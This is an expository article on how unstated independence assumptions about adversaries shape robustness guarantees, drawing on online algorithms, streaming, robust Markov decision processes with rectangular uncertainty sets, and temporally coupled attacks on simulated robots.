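# Hidden independence assumptions about adversaries in AI robustness guarantees

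## What a robustness guarantee assumes about its adversary

A robustness guarantee is a claim that an AI system will keep performing above a stated level while something works against it. Designers want such guarantees for spam filters, image classifiers in self-driving cars, and chatbots that strangers try to misuse. Whatever works against the system, usually called the "adversary", may be a person, a program, or a stand-in for bad luck, as when an engineer asks how a drone would fly if every gust came from the worst direction.

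Imagining an adversary is useful in practice even where none exists, because random testing seldom finds rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) puts the chance that a million random trials will expose a system that fails one time in a billion at just under 0.1%. An adversary searching for that failure is much more likely to find it. If a strong adversary searches hard and finds nothing, the designer has some reason to trust the system against random failures too.

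All guarantees of this kind have the same form: for every adversary in a certain class, performance is at least so much. Write A for the class, P(a) for the system's performance against an adversary a, and v for the stated level. The claim is then

P(a) ≥ v for every a in A,

which amounts to a claim about the single worst member of A. Everything turns on what A contains. No system can withstand an adversary who is free to do anything, since such an adversary could simply corrupt the stored numbers that make up a neural network. At the other extreme, almost any burglar alarm works against every burglar who rings the bell first.

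### The threat model

Researchers describe the class of adversaries a guarantee covers in a threat model, which specifies what the adversary can change and by how much, what it knows, and when it acts. Carlini and colleagues count the threat model as part of the defense. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

The changes an attacker may make vary widely between settings. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) orders these settings roughly from tight to loose. In the tightest, the attacker receives an input and must alter it so slightly that no person could tell. A pirate who streams a boxing match has more room, because he can crop or re-film the picture as long as the fight is still watchable. A spammer writes a message from scratch and only has to get the advertisement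 across. A thief with a stolen phone can hold anything up to its camera.

A budget limits the size of the permitted kind of change. For images, the budget is usually a number ε, and the attacker may turn a picture x into any picture x′ whose distance from x is at most ε. Under one common measure of distance, no single pixel may change by more than ε. To score a classifier, researchers look for the most damaging change within the budget for each picture, then average the damage over many pictures. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the result is an average over the data, not a worst-case guarantee. The attacker chooses the change but not the picture, which is drawn at random.

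The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker can see every detail of the model, to black-box access, where the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. The attacker's computing power also matters. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives the attacker plenty of it, to test whether a defense works at all rather than how much computing power it takes to break.

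The order in which the attacker and defender move can decide the outcome, and it is easy to overlook. If the attacker goes first, using a method that ignores the defender's model, the resulting inputs have a fixed statistical pattern, and the defender can train a new model on samples of them. If the defender goes first and the attacker studies the finished model to build each input, the defender has no fixed pattern to learn, because the attacker would build different inputs for a new model. Gilmer and colleagues blame confusion about the order of moves for a cycle in which researchers published methods of detecting attacks and others soon broke them.

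### Four independence assumptions

Many threat models contain a further supposition, that the adversary's choices have nothing to do with something else. Authors often leave it unstated, and readers have to infer it from the proof or from the way the authors ran their tests. It comes in four versions:

- The adversary's choices in different places are unrelated. A traveller allows for the longest possible delay on each of three trains, as if each delay had its own cause.
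- The choices do not depend on the defender's random choices or past behavior. A night watchman rolls dice to pick his route and trusts that no burglar can see the dice.
- The attacker settled on the attack before the defense existed. A bank teaches its clerks to recognize the forged notes already in its drawer.
- The attacker stays inside the permitted set of changes. A householder fits a better lock to the front door and forgets the window.

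In the traveller's case, "unrelated" can mean that every combination of choices is possible, so the adversary may do its worst everywhere at once. Planning theorists call such a set of possibilities rectangular. "Unrelated" can also mean statistically independent, so that the chance of two events happening together is the product of their separate chances. If each of two locks stops nine burglars in ten, multiplying gives one burglar in a hundred who gets through both. But if the same picks can open both locks, the figure could be as high as one in ten. A coupled adversary is one whose choices in different places are linked, either by a shared limit (one repair crew that can hold up only one train a day) or by a common plan (one set of picks for both locks).

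The bank prepares its clerks for a static attack, one that stays the same whatever the defense is. An adaptive attacker designs the attack with knowledge of the defense or changes it in response to what the defense does, like a forger who learns what the clerks look for and prints different notes.

Gilmer and colleagues use a stop sign to show how the permitted set of attacks can exclude an easier one. Papers on image classifiers often cite an attacker who makes tiny changes to a stop sign in order to crash self-driving cars. Such an attacker could instead knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Carlini and colleagues accept that limiting attackers to small pixel changes matches real threats poorly, but they argue that the narrow test is still worth passing because a classifier that fails it will almost certainly fail against less restricted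 attackers. They add that an attack from outside the stated threat model does not break a defense, since its designers never claimed to stop it. The two positions are compatible, and neither group supports inferring safety on the road from robustness against small pixel changes.

### Whether the opponent sees the coin

Suppose a program hides a prize behind one of two doors and flips a coin to choose the door. An opponent who must name a door in advance finds the prize half the time, even if he has read the program. An opponent who sees the coin finds it every time. The guarantee "safe with probability one half" therefore holds only against the first opponent.

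Now suppose they play many rounds, and the opponent sees where the prize was in earlier rounds. If the program flips a new coin each round, this history doesn't help the opponent, and the prize is still safe half the time. If the program flips once and reuses the result, the opponent learns the door in round one and takes the prize in every later round.

*On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms* (Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues, 1994; first presented in 1990) defines this distinction precisely for online algorithms, which must answer each request before seeing the next. Raghavan and Snir developed closely related ideas. An oblivious adversary writes the whole sequence of requests in advance, knowing the algorithm but not its coin flips. An adaptive adversary chooses each request after seeing the algorithm's answers to the earlier ones. There are two kinds of adaptive adversary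 because the theory compares how well the algorithm and the adversary serve the same requests. An adaptive online adversary must serve each request as it makes it, while the stronger adaptive offline adversary can wait until the end and serve the whole sequence optimally.

Caching shows how much assumptions about the adversary matter. A computer has a fast memory with room for K pages of data, and whenever a program requests a page that is not there, the computer must fetch it and throw another page out. A caching method is judged by its competitive ratio, which is the number of fetches it makes divided by the number that a planner who knew all the requests in advance would have needed. Without randomness, no caching method can guarantee a ratio below K. If the program uses K + 1 pages, one is always missing from the fast memory, and an opponent who knows the method can work out which one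 and request it every time, so every request requires a fetch. The planner always throws out the page that will not be needed for longest, and so fetches only about once in K requests.

Randomness can keep an adversary from knowing which page is missing. *Online algorithms* (Albers, 2003) describes a method that removes a random page from among those not recently used. Against an oblivious adversary, its ratio is at most 2(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K), which grows logarithmically with K. For K = 100 this bound is about 10, whereas deterministic methods can guarantee no better than 100. An adaptive adversary can see which page was just removed and request it, so no randomized method can guarantee a ratio below K against it.

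Ben-David and colleagues proved that randomness never helps against the adaptive offline adversary, whatever the task. They treat the problem as a game between a requester and an answerer. Suppose a randomized program achieves a given ratio. The requester then can't have a strategy that prevents every possible series of answers from achieving that ratio, because such a strategy would defeat the program whatever random choices it made, and therefore on average too. So the answerer must always have a safe reply, and a deterministic program can achieve the same ratio by giving those replies.

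Despite this early work, the oblivious adversary remained the standard assumption in the neighboring field of streaming algorithms, which keep a small summary of data too large to store. Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, report that for more than twenty years proofs in that field assumed that the data did not depend on the algorithm's random choices. They retell a simple attack on random sampling. A program estimates the median of a stream from a sample, keeping each number with some fixed probability. The opponent first sends 0.5, then 0.75 if the program keeps it or 0.25 if not. He continues to send the midpoint of the remaining range, moving up after each number the program keeps and down after each one it discards. Every kept number is then smaller than all later numbers, and every discarded number is larger, so the sample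 consists of exactly the smallest numbers in the stream. If the program keeps 100 numbers out of 1,000, its estimate of the median will be roughly the 50th smallest number instead of about the 500th.

The adversary in such cases need not be malicious. Woodruff and Zhou give the example of a database user who refines each query based on the last answer, which makes the input depend on the algorithm's past coin flips.

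Dropping the assumption sometimes greatly increases the memory a method needs and sometimes barely affects it. *Separating Adaptive Streaming from Oblivious Streaming* (2021) proves that, for one problem, any method that withstands adaptive input needs vastly more memory than a method for oblivious input. Another standard task is estimating the sum of the squared item counts in a stream with insertions and deletions. For this task, Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* that greater accuracy takes no more extra memory under adaptive input than under oblivious input, apart from logarithmic factors.

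An oblivious adversary may know the program but not its random coin flips. The Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs made the same division between public and secret information in an 1883 article on military ciphers. His principle is that a cipher must stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) also gives the shorter version by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory: "the enemy knows the system".

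Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. A defender may keep a secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. New coin flips for each input meet both conditions, but a single random number added to every output does not, because an attacker who knows what the output should have been can find the number by subtraction.

### Errors in two directions

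Let R be the class of adversaries that a system will actually meet, and A the class that its guarantee covers. If A contains all of R, the guarantee holds in practice, because the worst adversary in R can do no more damage than the worst in A. It may still be too pessimistic, since the worst adversary in A may not be in R. If R contains an adversary outside A, performance against that adversary may fall below the guaranteed level v. Any theorem behind the guarantee is still correct, but it does not establish that performance will stay above v in use, which is what the system's owner cares about.

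Too much pessimism also does harm, because people act on it. Suppose each of the traveller's three trains can be an hour late, so he allows for three hours of delay. If a single repair crew causes all the delays and can hold up only one train a day, the true worst case is one hour. Allowing three hours is safe, but if a coach takes two hours longer than the trains and is never late, he will choose the coach and arrive an hour later than he would have by train on the worst possible day.

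The same two errors can be quantified in caching. Ordinary software requests pages regardless of which ones the cache has evicted. A designer who plans for an adaptive adversary anyway will see no benefit in randomness and may settle for a guaranteed ratio of 100 when about 10 was available. The opposite error is to plan for an oblivious adversary when a user can tell which page has been evicted. The designer then relies on a ratio of about 10, but the user can raise it to 100 or more.

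Assuming that an adversary cannot see the coin, chose its attack early, or makes only the permitted changes restricts its freedom. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the error is dangerous because the adversary can do more than the guarantee allows for. Assuming that choices in different places are unrelated can give the adversary too much freedom, as the traveller did with the railway, or too little, as the owner of the two locks did with the burglar.

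### Proofs and tests

Some guarantees rest on proofs and others on tests. A proof covers every attack in A, including those nobody has thought of, so it gives a lower bound on a system's robustness. A test covers only the attacks that somebody ran. Because A may contain stronger attacks, a test can give only an upper bound. Carlini and colleagues call robustness "a negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works.

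A tester who concludes that a defense resists attacks in general, because the attacks tried against it failed, assumes that the untried attacks are no stronger. This assumption is weak when the tester reuses an existing attack, since its inventors tuned it against older defenses. Testers can check the assumption in at least one simple way, by comparing a defense's scores against stronger and weaker attackers. An attacker with more freedom can always imitate one with less, so a defense should never score better against the stronger attacker. Gilmer and colleagues found papers that reported higher robustness against white-box attackers, the stronger kind, than against black-box ones. The testers in those cases probably failed to find the best attack.

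Carlini and colleagues noted that the proofs available for image classifiers in 2019 generally covered only a particular set of pictures. A proof is also limited to its threat model. A certificate is a proved bound on how far an input can change before the output can change, and Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a certificate whose budget counts pixel changes is unlikely to cover a rotated image. A successful attack within A, the set of moves the threat model allows, is enough to refute a claim based on tests. If the claim has been proved, such an attack can only mean a mistake in the proof or the software, so an attacker facing a sound proof has to look for a move outside A.

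## Planning with rectangular uncertainty sets

Planning theory, where rectangular sets got their name, is a good place to see the drawbacks of assuming unrelated choices, because its smallest problems are easy to solve exactly by hand.

The standard model is the Markov decision process. An agent is always in one of finitely many states. In state s it takes an action a, moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and collects a reward r(s, a, s′). In medicine, for example, the state could be a patient's condition and the action a treatment. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1.

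A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. A stationary policy's choices depend only on the current state, while other policies' choices also depend on what happened earlier. The return R(π, P) is the expected total discounted reward from following π when the transition probabilities are P.

If the planner knows P, the best policy follows from the Bellman equation. Let v(s) be the most that the agent can expect to earn from state s onward. Then, for every state s,

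v(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)],

where the sum runs over the next states s′. The planner starts with any guess for v, puts it into the right-hand side, and repeats with the result. Each round shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ, so with γ = 0.9 it takes 44 rounds to bring the error below 1% of its starting size.

Planners rarely know P exactly, since they estimate it from records or take it from a simulator. The robust version of the problem replaces the single P with an uncertainty set U, which contains all the transition probabilities that the planner considers possible. The task is then to

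maximize over π the minimum over P in U of R(π, P).

If the true P lies in U, the policy is guaranteed to earn at least this maximum. The adversary usually represents the planner's ignorance of P. In the basic version, it knows the policy and picks one P before the agent starts, and it can't change P later.

### Solving the adversary's problem state by state

An uncertainty set U is s-rectangular if the planner can build it by listing, for each state s, a set U_s of possible transition probabilities out of s, and then allowing every combination. To test for this, the planner can combine the transitions out of some states from one member of U with the transitions out of the remaining states from another. If the result always belongs to U, the set is s-rectangular. An sa-rectangular set passes the same test when the transitions are combined by state-action pair instead of by state. In the medical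 example, an s-rectangular set can represent the belief that two treatments for the same condition either both work well or both work badly, but an sa-rectangular set can't.

In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) explains why these sets make the problem solvable by looking at it from the adversary's side. Once the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary has its own planning problem, in which its "actions" in state s are the members of U_s and its reward is the agent's loss. Because its choice in one state does not restrict its choice in another, this is an ordinary Markov decision process, whose Bellman equation has a minimum in place of the maximum. The line of that equation for state s involves only the transitions out of s, so the adversary can solve each line separately and combine the answers. Rectangularity ensures that the resulting P is in U.

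Letting the planner choose the policy as well gives the robust Bellman equation:

v(s) = max over π(· | s) of min over P_s in U_s of Σ π(a | s) P_s(s′ | a) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)],

where the sum now runs over actions and next states. Repeated substitution still shrinks the error by the factor γ each round. One vast problem has become a small contest in each state.

With an sa-rectangular set, the planner finds the worst case for each action and takes the action whose worst case is best, so it doesn't need to randomize. With an s-rectangular set, it may have to. In that case, the theorem that a stationary policy is optimal also requires U to be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two members of U is also in U.

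Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui published the main results for sa-rectangular sets in 2005. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) credits Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) with introducing s-rectangular sets, showing that they are tractable, and proving that the problem for general sets is NP-hard.

### Why general sets are hard

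A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also solve many other problems that have no known fast method. One is deciding whether a road map allows a round trip that visits every town exactly once. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors that turns this question into a robust planning problem.

The towns are the states. The agent has only one action, so the adversary alone decides where it goes next, within the limits set by the roads. The agent starts in its home town and earns 1 whenever it is there, so the adversary wants to keep it away. As always, the chances of going from a town to each of the others add up to 1. The uncertainty set also requires the chances of arriving in a town, summed over all the towns of origin, to add up to 1. This second rule links the states, because the more likely the agent is to go to a town from one place, the less likely it can be to go there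 from the others.

With n towns, the arrival rule forces the average time between visits home to be at most n steps. The adversary does best if every absence lasts exactly n steps, which gives a return of 1 + γⁿ + γ²ⁿ + … = 1/(1 − γⁿ). It can arrange this only if the roads allow a tour of all the towns. A fast method for computing the worst case would therefore also be a fast way to tell whether a tour exists. The agent has no decisions to make here, so even checking the guarantee of a given policy is hard.

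Without the arrival rule, the set is rectangular and the problem becomes easy to solve, but the answer changes. With three towns, each joined to the other two, and γ = 0.9, the worst return under the arrival rule is 1/(1 − 0.9³), or about 3.69. Without the rule, the adversary sends the agent from home to the second town, then back and forth between the second and third forever, so the agent earns 1 at the start and nothing afterwards.

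The robust Bellman equation is not a reliable way to plan with a coupled set, because it uses only the options available in each state taken separately. It therefore gives the same answer for a coupled set as for the smallest s-rectangular set that contains it. Grand-Clément proves that the equation gives the right answer for all rewards, starting points and discount factors only if U is s-rectangular, or becomes so once all weighted averages of its members are added. Particular problems with coupled sets may still be easy.

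### One unknown behind two states

Consider a small example from Grand-Clément, retold here as a story. A coin flip sends a street trader to one of two stands for a single day, and p is the unknown chance of rain. At the ice cream stand, opening earns 1 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains, while staying shut loses 1. At the umbrella stand, opening earns 1 if it rains and loses 1 if it is dry, while staying shut earns 0.

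The trader should always open the ice cream stand, since that never earns less than 0. The open question is how often to open the umbrella stand. If he opens it with probability q, his average earnings are

½(1 − p) + ½q(2p − 1).

Suppose both stands are in the same town, so one p governs both. The expression is linear in p, so the worst case is at p = 0 or p = 1. At p = 0 he earns (1 − q)/2, and at p = 1 he earns q/2. The smaller of these is largest at q = ½, where both equal 0.25. With this q, he earns 0.25 on average for every value of p, because rain helps one stand exactly as much as it hurts the other.

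With a rectangular set, the adversary can choose the chance of rain separately for each stand. It makes rain certain at the ice cream stand and sunshine certain at the umbrella stand. The trader's earnings are then ½ × 0 + ½q × (−1) = −q/2. His best policy is never to open the umbrella stand, which guarantees him 0. If he keeps the policy he designed for a single town, with q = ½, he loses 0.25 on average.

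| Policy | Guarantee if one p governs both stands | Guarantee if each stand has its own p |
|---|---|---|
| Open the umbrella stand half the time | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Never open the umbrella stand | 0 | 0 |

The rectangular plan is safe whether or not the coupling is real. If it is real, a trader who follows this plan gives up a guaranteed 0.25, but does not necessarily earn less on a given day. With one shared p, the cautious trader earns (1 − p)/2, which is more than 0.25 whenever rain is less likely than not. The plan that relies on the coupling is better only if the coupling exists. If the stands are in different towns, its guaranteed gain of 0.25 becomes a possible loss of 0.25. A planner should therefore have a reason for coupling two states, such as a known common cause. A pattern in past data is weaker support, since two towns can have the same weather for years and then differ.

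### What the adversary sees, and when it can change its mind

So far the adversary has picked P once. But in many applications the transition probabilities can drift, or an opponent can change them on purpose. Grand-Clément uses a second small example to show how much this matters.

An agent repeatedly chooses between two doors. One leads to a room with a prize worth 1 and the other to an empty room, and both rooms lead back to the doors. The agent collects a prize at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on. With a discount factor of 0.9, finding every prize is worth

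0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + … = 0.9/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.74.

Suppose first that the prize is always behind the same door, though the agent doesn't know which. A learning policy opens a random door on the first visit. Whatever it finds there reveals where the prize is, and from then on it opens the right door every time. Its guarantee is half of the first prize plus all the later ones:

½ × 0.9 + (0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …) ≈ 0.45 + 3.84 = 4.29.

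No policy can guarantee more, because the first visit has to be a guess. A stationary policy can't depend on the outcomes of earlier visits, so its best guarantee comes from opening a random door every time, which gives ½ × 4.74 ≈ 2.37.

Next, suppose the adversary can move the prize before each visit, without seeing which door the agent is about to open. Random choice still guarantees 2.37, and no policy guarantees more, since the adversary can always put the prize behind the door that the agent is less likely to open. The learning policy's guarantee falls to 0.45, the half-prize from the first visit, because even an oblivious adversary can move the prize after that visit and leave it there while the agent keeps opening the other door.

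Finally, if the adversary places the prize after seeing which door the agent chose, the agent never finds it, so every policy has a guarantee of 0.

| Adversary | Learning policy | Random door each time | Best possible guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places the prize once | 4.29 | 2.37 | 4.29 |
| Can move it before each choice | 0.45 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| Moves it after seeing the choice | 0 | 0 | 0 |

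The set of possibilities in this example is s-rectangular, since only one state has any uncertainty, yet the robust Bellman equation gives 2.37 in the first case, where 4.29 is achievable. This happens because the set has only two members and so is not convex. If the door could hide the prize with any fixed probability p between 0 and 1, the adversary would choose p = ½. There would then be nothing to learn, and 2.37 would be the right answer. The learning policy would still lose nothing, because after the first visit it finds each prize with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below ½.

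Grand-Clément states general theorems for adversaries that can choose new transition probabilities from U at every step. These adversaries all remember the past but differ in what they know about the current step. The theorems use the rectangular extension of U, the smallest rectangular set that contains U.

An adversary that sees both the current state and the action before choosing can do exactly as much damage as one that picks a fixed P from the sa-rectangular extension. In the door example, the guarantee is 0 because this extension contains a case that the original set excludes, in which both doors lead to the empty room. If the adversary sees the state but not the action, no stationary policy does worse against it than against the worst fixed P in the s-rectangular extension. Against each adversary, some stationary policy is optimal, so the agent gains nothing from memory.

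These results show that, for a stationary policy, an s-rectangular set has the same effect as letting the adversary see the current state and choose afresh each time. A planner who adopts such a set may think of it as saying that the unknowns in different states are unrelated. The street trader faces the same problem if someone who knows where the coin has sent him sets the weather in a single town. That person can bring rain on ice cream days and sunshine on umbrella days, so the shared p does not protect him.

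Coupling between states still limits the adversary somewhat if it must choose before it sees the current state, but being able to change its choice over time can make a large difference. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent with no choices to make moves between two rooms and earns 1 whenever it stays in the same room for a step. The adversary picks λ, the probability that the next room is the first one, which must be the same in both rooms. If λ is fixed over time, the adversary's best choice with γ = 0.9 is about 0.47, and the agent, starting in the first room, still earns about 4.99. If λ can change at each step, the adversary alternates between 0 and 1, so the agent changes rooms at every step and earns nothing. The adversary doesn't need to see the current room, because its last choice determined where the agent went.

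*On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2025) checks 36 combinations of planner and adversary. The combinations differ in what each side can use (the whole history, the current state and time, or only the current state), in the kind of rectangular set, and in whether the planner can randomize. The robust Bellman equation fails in five of them, where the planner can learn something about the adversary from experience and exploit it later, as the learning policy does with the doors.

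Wang and colleagues give a learning method for the most practical of these cases, in which a planner with memory faces a fixed but unknown environment. The method becomes optimal as the discount factor approaches 1. The door example shows why a long horizon helps. With γ = 0.99, finding every prize is worth about 49.7, and the planner still loses only about half a prize while learning which door to open.

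Whether to rely on such a method depends on whether the environment is fixed. Wang and colleagues point out that hidden variables can make a real system look as if it responds to its own history, even without an opponent. They recommend an adversary with memory for such systems.

### Confidence sets for many states at once

Planners usually build uncertainty sets from data. They record what happened after each action, estimate the transition probabilities out of each state, and put a margin around each estimate. The policy computed from the resulting set U earns its promised return with a probability at least as high as the chance that U contains the true P, a guarantee that Grand-Clément gives as an exercise.

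But U has to be correct for every state at once. Suppose a planner builds a 95% confidence set for each of 100 states, using a procedure that captures the true values 95% of the time. On average, five of these sets will miss the true values. Allowing every combination gives an s-rectangular set, which contains the true P only if none of the 100 sets miss. If their errors are independent, the chance of this is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

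A planner who labels the resulting policy "95% safe" is therefore claiming far more than the theorem supports. The theorem gives only a lower limit, though, so the guarantee may fail less than 99.4% of the time. The computed worst case also puts the other 95 or so states at the bad ends of their ranges all at once, and this pessimism can make up for a few misses. But one miss in a state that the agent visits constantly may be enough to break the guarantee.

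The usual repair is the union bound. The chance of at least one failure is no greater than the sum of the separate chances, however the errors are related. If each of the 100 sets has a 99.95% confidence level, the chance that at least one misses is at most 100 × 0.05% = 5%.

Raising the confidence level of each set makes it wider. For a single estimate with normally distributed error, moving from 95% to 99.95% widens the margin from 1.96 standard errors to 3.48. Getting back to the original width would take about 3.2 times as much data. If the errors are independent, nearly all of this widening is needed for 95% joint confidence, because the probability that 100 such sets all contain their true values is 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or 95.1%. If instead a single fault in the data affects every estimate, so that the sets either all contain their true values or all miss them, the original 95% sets were already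 enough.

The wider sets also let the adversary combine larger errors across estimates. In the worst corner of the rectangular set, all 100 estimates are wrong by 3.48 standard errors in the harmful direction, and the squared errors add up to about 1,200. If the errors are independent and normal, that sum stays below about 124 in 95% of cases. A set that limits the sum to 124 has the same 95% coverage, but an adversary who spreads the error evenly can shift each estimate by only 1.1 standard errors. This set is not rectangular, because the limit applies to all the states jointly.

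### Between rectangular and general sets

Kumar and colleagues study sets of this kind. Their set contains every P whose L_p distance from a central estimate of the transition probabilities, computed over all states and actions together, is at most β. For p = 2, this distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes, so the set is a ball. Shared budgets also matter for disturbances that persist over time and for certificates that cover many predictions at once.

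Kumar and colleagues argue against rectangular sets by comparing volumes. A circle fills 79% of the smallest square around it, but a ten-dimensional ball fills only about 0.25% of its cube, and the share keeps shrinking as the number of dimensions grows. Most of a high-dimensional cube lies near its corners, where many errors are large at once, and they regard such corners as very unlikely. That judgment depends on the errors having largely separate causes. If one faulty sensor or one change in the economy can disturb every state, the corners may be the main danger. Comparing volumes also exaggerates the disadvantage of the cube, because the planner cares about how much worse the worst point is. In the example with 100 estimates, the evenly spread error was about three times as large in the rectangular set, a much smaller difference than the ratio of volumes suggests.

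The proof that planning with general sets is NP-hard doesn't carry over to these balls. As Kumar and colleagues explain, the proof relies on sets with many flat faces, each encoding one constraint of a hard problem, and a ball has no such faces. They are right to call the problem only "potentially tractable", because the failure of one hardness proof does not provide a fast method.

What they do provide is a way to evaluate a given policy. Any particular way of dividing the budget β among the pairs of state and action gives an sa-rectangular set, for which the worst case has a known formula. The ball is the union of these sets over all possible divisions, so the adversary's problem is to find the most damaging division. For a fixed policy the worst return is

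J − γ × max over b and k of ⟨k, v⟩⟨d, b⟩ / (1 + γ⟨k, w⟩),

where ⟨x, y⟩ means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up. J is the return under the central estimate, v lists the value of each state, and d lists how often the agent visits each state, with later visits discounted. The adversary chooses b, the share of the budget that it spends in each state, and k, the pattern in which it moves probability from some next states to others. The list w gives the total discounted budget that the agent will meet from each state onward.

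The numerator is large when the adversary uses its budget in states that the agent visits often and moves probability away from valuable states. The pattern k is the same in every state, and only the amount varies. In experiments, the algorithm did much better than brute-force search. But it only evaluates policies. Finding the best one takes a further search that needs the worst case at every step. The formula also assumes that β is small enough for every point in the ball to be a valid set of probabilities.

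In a factor model, each row of transition probabilities is a fixed, known mixture of a few unknown distributions, called factors, and the adversary chooses each factor separately. One factor may influence many states, which couples them, so the uncertainty set is generally not rectangular. The papers that introduced these models reported that they were tractable. Grand-Clément shows that this is true if the reward does not depend on the next state, but that in this case the coupling does not make the guarantee any less pessimistic. The adversary wants each factor to lead to states of low value, wherever the agent is now. Its aims in different states therefore never conflict, and the worst case is the same as for the sa-rectangular extension.

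Coupling helped the street trader because his reward depended on what happened next, with rain good at one stand and bad at the other. With such rewards, factor models are no longer tractable. Grand-Clément proves, using an argument that ChatGPT helped to find, that evaluating a policy is then NP-hard even with a single factor. In an ordinary Markov decision process, a planner can remove the dependence by replacing each reward with its average over next states. That does not work here because the average depends on the unknown probabilities.

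Another approach limits how often the adversary can act. In the "lightning does not strike twice" model, the transition probabilities follow a known central estimate except on at most k occasions during a run. The traveller whose trains share one repair crew faces the case k = 1. The planner adds a counter to the state to record how many deviations have already occurred. A problem with 100 states and at most three deviations becomes one with 400 states. In the enlarged problem, the adversary's options depend only on the current state and counter, so a robust Bellman equation holds again.

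A generalization called k-rectangularity replaces the counter with a label for the set of choices the adversary still has. It works if there are never more than k such sets, and it multiplies the number of states by up to k. It also requires that the number of steps is fixed and that the agent never visits the same state twice. Some simple coupled uncertainty sets need a k so large that the enlarged problem is too big to solve.

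Both models assume that the agent can see what the adversary has done. Grand-Clément stresses that this departs sharply from the usual setting, in which the agent sees only the state it has reached. A traveller knows when a train is late, but a doctor whose patient gets worse cannot tell whether the odds had changed or the patient was unlucky, and so cannot reliably keep the count the policy depends on.

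## Go programs and simulated robots facing newly trained opponents

The planners in the last section could compute the worst case because they had few enough states to treat one at a time. That doesn't work for a walking robot, whose joint angles and speeds vary continuously, or for Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible states. Engineers train agents for such tasks by reinforcement learning. The agent acts and collects rewards, and a program adjusts its neural network to make actions that led to high rewards more likely. To make the agent robust, engineers often use adversarial training, in which the agent practices against a second policy, the adversary, that is trained to earn whatever the agent loses.

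Adversarial training searches for the worst case instead of calculating it. Like any other test, a trained adversary gives only an upper limit on the agent's worst-case reward, and the limit is exact only if the search found the worst case. If the search is poor, the agent learns to withstand only the attacks it meets in training, and testing fails to find the others.

### Robots pushed steadily in one direction

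Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, exposed this weakness by giving the attacker less freedom. Most earlier work limited each disturbance separately. If p_t is the disturbance at step t, its size ‖p_t‖ could not exceed a budget ε, whatever the attacker had done before. A state attack adds p_t to the robot's sensor readings, while an action attack adds it to the motor commands. Liang and colleagues kept this limit and added another:

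‖p_{t+1} − p_t‖ ≤ ε̄,

with ε̄ usually a fifth of ε. Under the first limit alone, a wind can blow southeast at full strength in one step and northwest at full strength in the next. The extra limit makes that reversal take at least ten steps, because the disturbance must change by 2ε and can change by only ε/5 at a time.

They used five tasks from the physics simulator MuJoCo, in which the agent controls a hopping leg, a two-legged walker, a running "half-cheetah", a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid. They trained each kind of agent with 10 random seeds, kept the one with the median robustness, and averaged its rewards over 100 episodes. For the attacks, they trained new adversaries from scratch against each finished agent. Their own method is called GRAD. The strongest earlier method, WocaR-PPO, prepares an agent for its worst case without training an adversary. Liang and colleagues' first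 version, from July 2023, gives these average rewards under state attacks:

| Task | WocaR-PPO, no attack | WocaR-PPO, uncoupled | WocaR-PPO, coupled | GRAD, no attack | GRAD, uncoupled | GRAD, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,588 | 2,570 | 2,298 | 3,345 | 2,899 | 2,867 |
| Walker | 4,102 | 2,715 | 2,562 | 4,089 | 3,108 | 2,945 |
| Half-cheetah | 6,032 | 4,225 | 4,136 | 6,149 | 4,447 | 4,526 |
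| Ant | 5,576 | 3,145 | 3,046 | 5,376 | 3,397 | 3,519 |
| Humanoid | 5,781 | 2,236 | 1,974 | 5,772 | 2,787 | 2,864 |

WocaR-PPO earned 2% to 12% less reward under coupled attacks than under uncoupled ones, even though the uncoupled attackers had more freedom. Gilmer and colleagues found the same warning sign in papers on image classifiers. Every coupled attack also obeys the per-step limit, so the uncoupled attackers missed attacks available to them, and the rewards measured against those attackers overstated the agent's robustness.

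The first version contains 20 comparisons in which the same earlier agent faced both kinds of attack, on its sensors, its motors or either. The coupled attack did more damage in 19 of them, all except WocaR-PPO on the half-cheetah under action attacks. It did the most damage to AR-PPO, an older method that copes well only with random noise. On the humanoid, AR-PPO's reward under action attacks fell from 1,117 to 585.

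Liang and colleagues offer two explanations. A steady push in one direction is harder to balance against than alternating pushes, and a smaller range of choices makes a strong attack easier to find. Only the second can explain why the uncoupled attackers did worse, since they could have pushed steadily too. Another experiment also supports the second explanation. Attacks on WocaR-PPO did well when the limit ε̄ was 0.02 and became weaker as the researchers loosened it, even though a looser limit only gave the attacker more options.

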